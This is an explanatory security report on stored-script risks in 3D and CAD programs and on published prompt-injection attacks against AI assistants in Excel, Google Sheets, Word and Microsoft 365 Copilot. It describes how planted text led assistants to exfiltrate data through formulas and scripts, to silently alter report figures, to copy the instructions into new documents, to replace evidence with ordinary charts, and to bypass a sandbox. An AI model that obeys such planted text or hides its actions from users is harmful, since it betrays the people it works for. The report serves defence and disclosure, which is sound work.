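A vendor can remove a bug with an update, but a script that uses an intended feature will still work in the next version unless the vendor restricts the feature or the user turns it off. Calling such a script an "exploit" may lead people to think that an up-to-date program is safe. The word is easier to justify when a program runs a stranger's script without the user's permission, as Blender did in 2009.

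### What the vendors' defences block

Soon after Medre, a 2013 AutoCAD update added controls that could block script files or limit them to trusted folders, but Autodesk left these controls off by default. WeLiveSecurity (2013), ESET's news site, reports that Autodesk and Microsoft researchers presented a test of six AutoCAD malware variants on the updated program. All six ran with the default settings, and none ran with the controls on. AutoCAD 2014 asked the user by default before running code from an untrusted folder.

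Programs since then have restricted stored scripts in different ways:

| Defence | Default | What it blocks | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender's auto-run setting | Scripts off since 2013 | Stored scripts that would run on opening, including Python drivers | Anything the user's account can do, once the user allows the scripts |
| 3ds Max's Safe Scene Script Execution | On, since version 2022 | System commands, all Python and most outside .NET code in scripts stored in a scene | Changes to the scene; reading files |
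| VRED's restricted Python | On | New network connections, new processes, and file access through Python's input and output modules | Any operation the user allows or exempts |
| Maya's security preferences (2024) | On for Maya's own language, off for Python | Listed commands in scripts that run when a scene loads | All stored Python, until the user changes the setting |
| Autodesk's scanners | Part of newer 3ds Max versions; a separate download for Maya | Malicious scripts that Autodesk already knows | New scripts |

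Barton (2013), in *Python script auto-execution changes*, recorded the code change that turned off auto-run in Blender and added a prompt. The prompt is still all or nothing, so a rig allowed to run Python to draw its buttons gets the same disk access as StealC's script did.

Blender users can allow scripts for one file, or turn on auto-run generally and exclude certain folders. Blender's documentation describes a typical setup that trusts every folder except the one for downloads. Trust then depends on the file's current location, whereas the Mark of the Web records where the file came from. A downloaded model therefore becomes trusted when someone moves it into a project folder, as people do with models they intend to use.

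In 3ds Max, Safe Scene Script Execution allows scripts stored in a scene to use some commands and blocks others. Autodesk's *Safe Scene Script Execution* explains that these scripts may work on the scene and its assets but may not use commands that reach the operating system or communicate with other computers. Autodesk's *Safe Scene Script Execution Blocked Commands* adds that they cannot write to program files or to the folders from which 3ds Max loads scripts and plug-ins. Blocking those folders makes it much harder for a script like ALC2 to install itself.

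A stored script can still read files and damage the scene. Plug-ins are another gap, because Autodesk expects other companies' plug-ins to check the security settings before they do anything risky for a script. It warns developers that users may fall victim to attacks if they don't. According to Autodesk's *3ds Max Security Features*, the software began protecting script and plug-in folders only in version 2022.3, when it also began blocking unsafe commands in custom attributes, a type of data that users can attach to objects.

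3ds Max's restrictions cover scripts stored in scene files, not code that a user types in or runs from a separate file. Whether they cover an agent's generated scripts depends on the connector. An add-on that passes a script to 3ds Max can specify whether the script came from the scene, and 3ds Max applies the restrictions unless the add-on marks the script as coming from elsewhere. Since version 2022.1, MAXScript has also had functions that run any code as if the restrictions were on, and a connector's developer could use them for everything an agent writes.

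**VRED and Maya.** VRED is Autodesk's program for making realistic images of product designs. It restricts Python with what its manual calls a sandbox, but the user can grant exceptions. According to Autodesk, when a stored script tries a blocked operation, VRED asks the user whether to allow it. The user can apply the answer to every later use of the same command, or exempt whole Python modules. This prompt is more informative than Blender's because it concerns a particular action, so most people would probably hesitate if a script in a car model tried to open a network connection.

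Maya has a similar check for Python and another for unexpected changes to the startup file, but both are off by default. Autodesk's *Security preferences*, for the 2024 version, strongly recommends turning on the Python check before loading a file from an untrusted source. The Maya scripts of 2020 and 2024 used both Python and the startup file, so a studio that uses Maya should turn on both checks.

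**Scanners.** Autodesk's scanners, unlike the blocks, remove a malicious script from the scene, so the file no longer endangers colleagues who have less protection. For that reason, Autodesk's *Security Preferences* recommends using the scanner together with Safe Scene Script Execution. The 3ds Max scanner also works during unattended rendering, but Autodesk says it is not a substitute for antivirus software.

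Autodesk's scanners recognise scripts that the company has already studied. Its *Maya Security Tool FAQ* (2020) describes a search for known pieces of text. A critic posting as denisT.MaxDoctor on the 3ds Max forum showed that the tool looked for a fixed list of names and said he had already collected two dozen that were missing from it. He also claimed to have sent Autodesk an infected file that the tool could not clean. An Autodesk support specialist later asked him for the files. His claim about the missing names is plausible because new variants kept appearing. In *Another Maya malware in the wild*, a discussion among technical artists, a user reported a script that Autodesk's summer 2020 scanner missed.

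### Why users switch the defences off

Legitimate files often need the features that these settings block, such as the Python in an animator's rig. In 2013 Autodesk justified AutoCAD's permissive default partly by saying that many customers used automatic loading and that AutoCAD malware was rare. Both reasons were sound, but the second weakens as people write more worms.

A blocked command can also be difficult to trace, because the 3ds Max dialog names the command but not its location in the scene. Autodesk notes that a block does not prove that the command is malicious. It says users can either keep working and look for the script or, after making sure the scene comes from a trusted source, restart without the protection and reload it. The second option is much quicker. Maya's documentation likewise says that users may need to turn off all the security settings if Maya is blocking a file.

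Someone who follows this advice for one file may forget to change the setting back. An artist might turn on Blender's auto-run to use a colleague's rig and still have it on months later when they download a free model. Allowing scripts for a single file avoids this. Since 3ds Max 2022.2, administrators have been able to lock the settings on their network so that users can't change them.

Studios often render overnight on machines where nobody is there to answer a prompt, which gives them a reason to allow scripts in advance. Blender has a command-line option that does this regardless of the user's preferences, and a studio that adds it to its rendering command allows scripts in every file in the queue.

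Maya has a "command port" through which other programs can send it commands, and it asks the user for permission before running them. Autodesk (2025) reported that users were seeing this prompt when they had sent nothing. The company found no evidence of an attack and advised people who didn't need the port to turn it off. A user who has dismissed several false prompts may well click "Allow all" when an agent's connector triggers a real one.

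### Shared files and graphics workstations

The usual advice to open files only from people you trust is less effective in film, game and architecture projects, because those people also send files that they received from others. In the Maya discussion, one studio received an infected asset from an established outside partner, who had probably not noticed the infection. The partner's version of the same asset had been clean a week earlier. Bitdefender's theory about the 2020 espionage case was also that investors spied on their competitors through contractors.

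Users can rarely refuse to open other people's files. A reader who answered questions on a Blender help site told BlenderNation that many were impossible to answer without downloading the user's file. Users also get files from strangers through marketplaces, which Titterington notes may not scan uploads for malicious content.

A studio could open unfamiliar files in a virtual machine, as Blender recommends for its MCP server. However, 3D work needs a powerful graphics card, which an ordinary virtual machine often can't use directly, so a complex scene may be too slow to work on. Uzan notes that Blender typically runs on physical machines with graphics cards, so the attack avoids the sandboxes and virtual environments that might otherwise contain it. The artist's main workstation is also likely to hold client files and saved passwords.

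Security teams may not know this is happening. Titterington argues that they are often unfamiliar with the specialist tools other departments use and leave those tools out of their planning. For example, a company might block macros in every Word document but have no policy on Blender.

Blender follows the user's preferences even when another program starts it from the command line, so an agent that opens a downloaded model may run the scripts stored in it because someone turned on auto-run for a rig months earlier. An agent's launch command should include the Blender option that turns auto-run off regardless of the preferences.

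## Tracing how a project file can reach an agent's script

Vendors built most of the existing controls for stored scripts. An agent can also cause damage with a script that was in no file beforehand. Someone deciding whether to let an agent work on project files should look for four paths:

1. The agent opens a file, or marks it as trusted, and a stored script inside it runs.
2. Text in the file steers the agent into writing a harmful script.
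3. Someone installs a harmful add-on or skill for the agent. A skill is a set of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with programs included.
4. The agent writes a damaging script by mistake, and there is no attacker.

Which controls can help depends on whether a script is stored or generated. A scanner can examine a stored script before it runs, but scanning the file can't find a generated script, even if the file's author planted the text that led to it.

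### What happens when an agent opens a file

Excel has a separate macro setting for workbooks that a program opens. According to Microsoft, each time Excel starts, this setting returns to its lowest level, which enables all macros. A connector that controls Excel from outside may therefore run macros that a person would have had to enable by hand.

The connector's developer can choose a stricter level, which disables VBA macros without an alert. Even that level doesn't disable the older Excel 4.0 macros. If a file contains them, Excel asks the user whether to open it, and nobody is there to answer when an agent works overnight. Microsoft doesn't mention the Mark of the Web in its description of the setting. The 2022 block on macros in files with that mark may still work when a connector opens one, but an organisation should test this with a harmless macro before relying on it.

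An agent that reads the workbook with a separate library avoids the problem, because the macro interpreter is part of Excel.

In Blender, a script can override the user's auto-run preference. *Wm Operators*, part of Blender's scripting reference, lists commands that reload a file or recover an earlier version. Each has a "Trusted Source" option that lets the file's scripts run automatically. An agent with access to Python can set this option, making a decision that the user would normally make in a dialog. Even with auto-run off, anyone can still run a stored script in Blender's text editor. If an agent finds a setup script in a scene and runs it to complete its task, the result is much the same as auto-run.

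### Where an agent reads text

Ordinary project files contain a lot of text that people rarely look at. Anthropic's guide to its Excel add-in, *Use Claude for Excel*, lists cells, formulas and comments as places where someone could hide instructions. The add-in also reads workbook tab names. In a Blender scene, an agent may read text blocks and the names of objects, lights and materials. A technical drawing can contain layer names and notes.

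The text can also enter a file after the user has received or created it. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack on Claude for Excel that began when a user copied an outside data set into a workbook created on their own computer, so checking where the workbook came from would not have helped.

Claude for Excel does not support macros or VBA, but in testing Anthropic still found cases in which spreadsheet content could manipulate it into sharing sensitive information or changing important records. One route was formulas, some of which can fetch data from outside the workbook. A list of the places where an agent can run code should therefore include formulas.

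### Why a model can't reliably separate text from instructions

Database developers faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a field such as a search box, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the field's contents separately from the command so that the database never runs them.

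Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A model receives a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

Developers label each piece of text with its source and train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's results. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which label a passage had. The training passages were identical except for the label, so the probes could learn only the labels' effect on that activity.

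The researchers then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. Text written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct label, 83% with no label, and 85% when the researchers labelled it as the user's, so the model was identifying the text by its style.

This confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

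In another test, Ye and colleagues hid a request to upload a file of secrets in a web page that an agent had to summarise. The plain request succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on one small model. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate was 56–70%, so a model that resists one kind of planted text may still follow another.

The models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tests used web pages, and Anthropic found that the problem extends to spreadsheets. Applying these results to object names in a 3D scene is an inference, but a reasonable one, because an object name reaches the model as text from a tool, just as a web page does.

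### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own folder, where it recorded usage statistics and where the billing records were kept. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the output file, and the compiler, which did have permission, wrote its debugging output over the records.

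Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. An agent working on a stranger's scene is in a similar position. The user supplies the access and the request, while the scene's author supplies much of the text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call the confused deputy the most dangerous pattern in attacks on agents. They recommend recording who authorised each action and which untrusted content influenced it.

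Hardy's solution was to replace file names with references that also carry permission to use the file, so the user could not have supplied one for the billing records. David C doubts that any repair can fully remove the risk for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". David C's post also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

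Under the rule, an agent that reads a project file shouldn't have a tool that runs arbitrary scripts with the user's rights unless the user would let the file's author run a script on that computer. This strict standard would rule out using Blender's official connector on most downloaded models on an artist's main workstation. The artist could still use it in a virtual machine that contained only the downloaded scene.

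### Example: fixing typos in a stranger's scene

One of the demonstration tasks for Blender's official MCP server is to correct typos in the names of everything in a scene and report the changes. Suppose that a user gives an agent this task for a model downloaded from a marketplace:

1. The model's author chose the names of its objects, lights and materials before the user ever saw the file.
2. The user asks the agent to fix the typos.
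3. The agent calls a tool that lists the names. The tool returns them as text, which the client adds to what the language model reads, alongside the user's request.
4. The language model outputs a Python script to change the names.
5. The connector passes the script to Blender, which runs it with the user's rights.

The file author's text enters at step 3, and the language model outputs code at step 4. If the names steered the model, the script could do something other than renaming, and the connector would still run it because the tool accepts any Python. Turning off auto-run would not prevent this, because the scene doesn't need to contain a script.

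The agent can't avoid the risk by ignoring the names, because its task is to read them. Filtering out suspicious phrases wouldn't help much either. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. If the agent's tool could only rename things, the damage would be limited to bad names.

This example is an inference from how the connector works, and Blender's demonstration did not test it. The same reasoning applies to the community connector in Nous Research's *Blender Mcp*, which has one command that lists every object in the scene and another that runs arbitrary Python.

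Another of Blender's demonstration tasks asks for better names, to "apply if approved". That is safer than applying them at once, but the condition is only in the request, so the agent could still run the script first unless the client enforces approval. A user who approves a list of new names also may not have seen the code that will apply them.

### Harmful add-ons and skills

An attacker who controls a tool doesn't need to plant anything in a project file. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) lists abilities that attackers gain when a model becomes an agent, including controlling a tool and publishing content for the agent to find.

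Skills make this path harder to check than ordinary add-ons do. A skill can include programs, but its main content is written guidance, and the model decides during the task which tools to use. The same skill can therefore lead to different actions in different tasks, so reading it once isn't enough to know what an agent will do with it. Even a skill with no code could lead an agent to write a harmful script.

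*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) reports that the file-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. The researchers also tested the general-purpose agents OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. A malicious skill could download and run more code on all of them except IronClaw, where the test did not apply. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they would succeed. These agents also have wider access than a typical connector for creative software.

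A skill can take effect in an application the user wasn't thinking about when they installed it. Anthropic's guide says that skills a user has enabled in Claude are also available in the Excel add-in, and that Claude applies relevant ones automatically.

### Mistakes with no attacker

In Blender's renaming demonstration, an agent asked only to fix typos also changed the group name "GRP-rocks" to match the pebbles, although "rocks" is not a typo. The new name may well be better, but any script that looked for the group under its old name would no longer find it.

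In another demonstration, the agent looked for objects with more detail than they needed. Its first analysis missed an effect that doubled the number of polygons (the flat faces that make up a 3D surface) in a coat. Anyone using that analysis to simplify the scene would have started with the wrong polygon count.

A script can also skip warnings that people depend on. In *bpy.ops.wm.open_mainfile command overwrite the existing file without warning*, Himanshu-Jain (2023) reported that on Windows, a script could open a new file in Blender 3.4.1 without prompting the user to save the current one. The report is old and Blender's developers have closed it, so current versions may behave differently. Even so, an agent's connector needs its own way of saving work before a script runs.

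### Which older controls apply to which path

In the table, signature scanning means searching for patterns taken from known malware, not checking the digital signatures that identify a macro's publisher. Entries marked "inferred" are based on what each control checks, not on test results.

| Path | Auto-run off | Mark of the Web | Signature scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored script runs when the agent opens the file | Applies, unless a connector or script overrides it | Applies to macros in labelled files in Office on Windows; needs testing with a connector | Applies to known scripts; can miss new ones |
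| Text in the file steers the agent | Does not apply: the harmful script isn't in the file | Does not apply: Office's block covers macros, not text (inferred) | Little help: the agent writes a new script each time (inferred) |
| Someone installs a harmful add-on or skill | Mostly does not apply (inferred) | Depends on whether the installing program checks the label (inferred) | Applies to known code; little help against written instructions (inferred) |
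| The agent makes a mistake | Does not apply | Does not apply (inferred) | Does not apply: there is no malware to recognise (inferred) |

Some applications have settings for add-ons that are similar to their auto-run settings. For example, Autodesk Maya's security preferences include a section on loading plug-ins. Where signature scanning applies, its quality matters. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's security audit recognised only one of the valid ways to write a particular risky command.

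As a design suggestion, connectors could check the Mark of the Web and refuse to give an agent a scripting tool while a labelled file is open. This would automatically apply the rule about dropping privileges, but it would miss files without the label, such as those that arrive through a synchronised folder.

### Tracing a particular set-up

The easiest place to start is the point where code runs, because there are usually fewer tools that run code than sources of text. Whoever is responsible for the set-up can then work backwards:

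1. Which tools accept a script, a formula or a command, and whose rights do they use?
2. What text can reach the model before it calls one of those tools?
3. Who could have written that text?
4. Which macro or auto-run setting applies when a program, not a person, opens the file?
5. What could a faulty script destroy, and is there a copy somewhere the script can't reach?

The second question usually takes the longest to answer. For example, a finance team might use Claude for Excel to compare a supplier's price list with its own budget. The supplier's cells and comments reach the model, possibly including text the supplier pasted from elsewhere. Anthropic says a single conversation can span the user's open workbook, presentation, document and inbox. An email from a stranger could therefore influence what the agent does to the budget, even if every workbook came from a colleague.

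Files the agent has already worked on belong on the list too. If a stranger's text influenced the notes an agent left in a scene, the next agent to open that scene will read those notes in a file that now appears to come from a colleague.

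## Published attacks on AI assistants in office software

In five published cases from November 2025 to July 2026, a file could make an AI assistant in office software work against its user. In four, a researcher planted text in a document or data set and the assistant followed it. The fifth is a flaw in Excel that Microsoft has described only briefly. None of the published accounts describes a real victim.

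| Product | What the user did | What the assistant read | What happened | Approval | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel | Asked for a chart comparing a financial model with industry figures | Figures copied from outside | Claude inserted a formula that sent financial data out | Claude asked, but did not show the formula | New warning and new default model by 24 November 2025 |
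| Ramp Sheets AI | Asked for a similar comparison | An imported data set | The assistant inserted the same kind of formula | None | Fixed on 16 March 2026, 25 days after the report |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Asked for help adding outside figures to a financial model | An imported sheet | The add-on ran an attacker's script, which took 12 workbooks | None, even with automatic edits off | Only an automated reply by 27 May 2026 |
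| Excel with Copilot Agent mode (CVE-2026-26144) | Not published | Not published | Copilot could send data out | None: Microsoft calls it "zero-click" | Update on 10 March 2026 |
| Copilot for Word | Drafted or edited a report using another document | That document | Copilot changed figures and copied the instructions into the report | None reported | Two mitigations; the attack still worked on 28 July 2026 |

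### Formulas that send data out

Excel's IMAGE function can send workbook data to a server without a macro. The function displays a picture from a web address. Excel requests the picture from a server, and whoever runs that server can read the full address, including any workbook data in it.

PromptArmor, a company that monitors the AI products its customers use, tested a prompt injection attack on Claude for Excel on 18 November 2025, during the private beta. The tester built a financial model in a blank workbook and pasted industry growth statistics into a second sheet. The statistics came with instructions that a person looking at the sheet wouldn't notice. The tester then asked Claude to compare the model with the industry data and produce a visualisation.

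Claude asked for permission under the label "Add visualization", without showing the formula it would insert or the web address it contained. Once the user agreed, Claude inserted the formula, which displayed an image too small to see. The address contained a summary of the confidential financial model, and the tester's server recorded revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins.

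In some runs the assistant also accidentally hid the evidence. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the blank cell as an error and replaced it with an ordinary chart. Anyone who later opened the workbook to investigate would have found a normal chart.

Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts an outside service, but no warning appeared in this test because the tester had created the workbook on the same computer. PromptArmor lists other cases in which Excel shows no warning, including when the user has marked the workbook or its folder as trusted. A broad Trusted Location can therefore remove this warning as well as the block on macros.

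Ramp, a US company that sells finance software, had nearly the same problem in Sheets AI, its web-based spreadsheet with a built-in assistant. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a user who imports growth statistics into a tab beside a confidential financial model and asks for a comparison. The assistant then inserts the formula without asking the user.

PromptArmor reported this to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, explaining that the report had arrived while it was changing how it handled reports from outside researchers, and announced a fix two days later. PromptArmor doesn't say in its account what the fix changed. The assistant may now ask before inserting such formulas, or it may refuse to insert them, which would protect users much better.

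### Anthropic's new approval screen

By the time PromptArmor retested the add-in on 24 November, Anthropic had changed its approval screen. Before inserting a formula that could contact an outside server, Claude for Excel now showed the formula and a red warning. This was an improvement because an unfamiliar web address gives a user who expects a chart a reason to refuse, which the earlier wording, "Add visualization", did not.

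The retest still found two gaps. The warning did not always appear, and PromptArmor suspected that a language model decided when to show it. If so, planted text might influence the warning as well as the assistant. The warning could also omit part of a formula, so a careful user might approve something they hadn't seen. PromptArmor's later article on Ramp describes the warning as displaying full formulas and mentions neither gap. Anthropic may have closed them, or the article may have been brief.

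Anthropic had also introduced a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor found much more resistant to the attack, though not immune. The attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which users could select. These results are a year old and newer models may do better, but an organisation that relies on a model's resistance should check which models its staff can choose.

PromptArmor first recommends that administrators restrict the whole organisation's access to the Excel features that make network requests. Even if a planted instruction led the assistant to write the formula, Excel would not contact the server. However, legitimate workbooks that use web images or live data may stop working properly.

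Approval designs vary a lot between products. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* reports that GPT for Excel and Sheets asks for approval only once per session, so the user may approve a harmless edit at the start and never see a harmful one made later.

### An assistant that could run scripts

A script can search for more data to send out, whereas a formula sends only what the assistant puts into it. The clearest published example comes from Google Sheets. Although Sheets is a web program, the example is relevant to desktop applications because OpenAI's ChatGPT add-on for Sheets can run scripts with the permissions the user has granted it, much as a Blender connector runs Python with the user's rights. The add-on had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its launch.

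In PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, a user working on an internal financial model imports an outside data set and asks ChatGPT to help integrate the figures. Hidden text in the imported sheet leads ChatGPT to run an attacker-controlled script. The script sends the financial model to the attacker's server, then finds a link in the model to a budget spreadsheet and takes that spreadsheet too. By following links in this way, it takes 12 workbooks.

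The attack worked even when the user had turned off "Apply edits automatically", although turning it off is meant to make ChatGPT ask before it acts. PromptArmor does not explain why. The setting may cover the assistant's own edits but not a script's actions, which few users would guess from its name. Pressing the stop button in the sidebar didn't stop a script that had already started.

Besides copying files, the script could edit workbooks. PromptArmor showed that it could also cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that recorded the user's prompts or asked for their OpenAI password. A user who noticed something odd and asked the assistant about it might be writing to the imitation instead.

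PromptArmor emailed OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and got an automated reply the same day. It wrote again on 12 and 18 May, got no further reply, and published its findings on 27 May. PromptArmor's timeline ends there, so anyone considering the add-on may want to ask OpenAI whether the add-on has changed since. ChatGPT workspace administrators can control access to it in their permission settings.

Anthropic and Ramp changed their products after PromptArmor's reports, which supports its account of those two cases. OpenAI had not confirmed its case in this way when PromptArmor published, so the evidence there is PromptArmor's own demonstration, including logs of the stolen model arriving on its server. PromptArmor also criticised OpenAI's documentation for not mentioning that the model could run scripts with the user's permissions. A buyer who relied on the documentation would have missed this important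 fact about the add-on.

### A flaw in Excel that an update fixed

CVE-2026-26144 is a flaw in Excel that Microsoft classifies as cross-site scripting, in which a program builds a web page from someone else's input without making that input harmless, so part of it can run as code. According to GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory in a public database, an attacker could "cause Copilot Agent mode to exfiltrate data via unintended network egress". Agent mode lets Copilot carry out multi-step tasks in a workbook.

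In its advisory, Microsoft rules out the Preview Pane as an attack route but does not describe the user's task, the contents of the file or what Copilot read. Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a law firm's explanation for its clients, describes an Excel file with a hidden script that runs when Excel processes the file. That fits the type of flaw, although the advisory doesn't mention a script.

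Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) also disagree about the severity. GCVE (2026) lists Microsoft's score of 7.5 out of 10, which assumes the attack needs no user action, and the NVD's score of 4.7, which assumes it does. If the user only has to open a workbook, the difference matters little in an office where people open workbooks all day.

It is unclear who found the vulnerability. Microsoft's advisory credits an anonymous finder, while STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026), a page in the security company's vulnerability tracker, credits the Microsoft Office Security Team.

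Microsoft released the fix on 10 March 2026 for Microsoft 365 Apps for Enterprise. It reported no attacks and rated exploitation unlikely, and the next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. An organisation that has installed Office updates since March no longer has this flaw. An update can't fix the other four cases as completely, because in those the assistant followed text it was supposed to read.

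### Instructions that copy themselves between Word documents

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, found that hidden instructions could spread from one Word document to another through Copilot. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised, then uses it as source material for a financial report. Copilot follows instructions hidden in the analysis, changing figures in the report and copying the instructions into it. When the employee shares the report and a colleague uses it as a source for another one, the same thing happens again without the original file.

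In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report. It did not mention the change or the copied text to the user, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

Copilot for Word removes formatting before it passes a document to the model, so the model also receives text that a person can't see. The user may not have chosen the document. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Copilot can find a planted file when it searches the user's OneDrive for relevant material. Advice to be careful about attachments does not cover this case.

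Måløy first gave Microsoft 90 days before he would publish. He extended this twice, to 144 days:

- **6 March 2026:** Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft, with videos and the exact text he used.
- **31 March:** Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on a mitigation.
- **3 April:** Microsoft releases the first mitigation, a new editing feature called "Edit with Copilot".
- **9 April:** Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works, but that a new version does. Microsoft opens a second case the next day.
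- **8 June:** Microsoft asks Måløy to delay publication until 15 July.
- **14 July:** Microsoft releases the second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
- **15 July:** Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, with the still newer GPT-5.6. He offers Microsoft two more weeks.
- **28 July:** Måløy publishes. The attack still works.

The first mitigation stopped one version of the attack. The model upgrade was meant to be a more general defense, but Måløy got past it in a day. His test shows that the attack could still succeed, but not whether it succeeded less often than before. PromptArmor found a newer model harder to manipulate in Excel. A better model probably lowers the risk, but Måløy's result is a good reason not to treat an upgrade as a fix.

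Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher". Måløy wrote that no robust mitigation existed for the wider class of attack and that customers could not fully fix it. Both statements can be true if Microsoft meant only the particular texts he had submitted. Måløy withheld the exact wording but published the rest, arguing that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about.

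Microsoft (2025) lists several defences against planted instructions, including tools that detect them, requests for the user's consent and fixed blocks on known ways of sending data out. The fixed blocks should be the most dependable, because they don't rely on a model's judgement. They would not have helped here, since the attack did its damage by changing the numbers and no data left the company.

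Detection is difficult because, as Måløy puts it, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". A model has to read the text to judge it, and reading it may influence the judgement. A separate detector has the same problem if it is also a language model. According to iTnews, Måløy also argues that a detector able to recognise such an attack would have to be about as capable as the model it protects.

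### How the Word case compares with macro viruses

Måløy's Word attack spreads from document to document much as the Concept macro virus did in 1995, but it needs no macro to copy itself, only text and an assistant that writes documents.

The hidden text can do much less than a macro, because it is limited to what Copilot can do in the document. It also does nothing until someone uses the document with Copilot. Unlike Melissa, it doesn't email itself to anyone, so it would spread only as fast as people reuse each other's documents. A language model may also leave out part of the text when copying it, whereas a macro copies itself exactly.

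*Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) puts Copilot's paid seats at 30 million, so the worm has many possible carriers. The damage could also be hard to notice, because a report with wrong figures looks like any other report. According to Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026), the attack is difficult to trace because legitimate users create and edit the infected documents.

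Microsoft's macro defences don't apply to plain text. PromptArmor makes the same point about text in spreadsheets, where anyone who can edit the file can plant it in any cell.

Copilot could refuse to write text that a reader can't see, much as Microsoft made it harder for macros to copy themselves into clean files. Ordinary software could check for hidden text without a language model. Planted text could still influence a draft, and an attacker might find a less obvious hiding place, but copies of it would be much easier to notice.

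Måløy proposes that generated documents carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. This would let an organisation find the other affected files, though it would not prevent an infection.

Until Microsoft has a better fix, Måløy advises people to review documents before giving them to Copilot and to review what it produces. Pasting a document into a plain-text editor reveals planted text by removing the formatting that hides it on screen. Comparing important figures with their original source would catch the kind of change Måløy demonstrated. People who don't use Copilot can turn it off in Word's options, as Malwarebytes suggests.

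### Files as a way out of Copilot

An assistant's own documents can also leak data. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) describes three ways an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells network and AI security products.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes three attacks in which the attacker's instructions arrive by email. The user asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot reads the attacker's unopened email while preparing the answer. Documents are involved only in getting the data out. In one of the attacks, Copilot saves a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in it. When Microsoft's background processing accesses the file, the data goes out with the request, even if the user never opens the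 file.

Another of the three attacks used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers bypassed this restriction and sent data to an outside server.

Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed them on its own servers between 17 September and 15 November, so customers had nothing to install. Cato knew of no affected customers.

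### What attackers have tried in practice

The best evidence of planted instructions in real use comes from web links rather than documents. Microsoft (2026) reported many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants through links behind buttons such as "Summarize with AI". Someone who clicks the button gets a summary, but the link also contains an instruction for the assistant to remember a company as the best in its field. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief later asks the assistant about cloud providers and gets a biased answer.

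Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies seem to have been promoting themselves, which is much less serious than stealing budgets, but the prompts show that people outside laboratories already plant instructions for assistants when they have something to gain. Måløy had demonstrated a similar attack on Copilot's memory, which Microsoft fixed for all its customers.

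The lack of known victims in the document cases is weak evidence of safety. A request for a picture looks like normal web traffic, and in PromptArmor's test the assistant sometimes replaced the formula with a chart. Few organisations would think to look for either sign. Criminals may have had little reason to try these methods so far, because ordinary password phishing still works.

Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell security products. PromptArmor, which found three of the five cases, offers monitoring of AI products. Malwarebytes, which reported on the Word attack but did not discover it, sells software that can turn Copilot off. Måløy published on a personal blog. Microsoft sells both Copilot and the tools that defend it, which may affect how it describes them. The best check on these accounts is how the vendors responded. Anthropic and Ramp changed their products,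 and Microsoft confirmed Måløy's findings.

PromptArmor's commercial interest is more likely to have affected which results it published than whether they are true. Its reports show that each attack can work but give no success rates. Its guide describes the pattern as consistent across Anthropic, Ramp, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but includes worked attacks only for Anthropic and Ramp. Buyers can't use these reports to rank the assistants, and an assistant with no published attack may not have been tested.

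## Checking the connector between an agent and creative software

A connector is usually a separate program from the application it controls, often by a different developer, so it can have security flaws even when the application is up to date. Much of the risk is visible in its tool list and installation instructions. Anyone approving one should find out:

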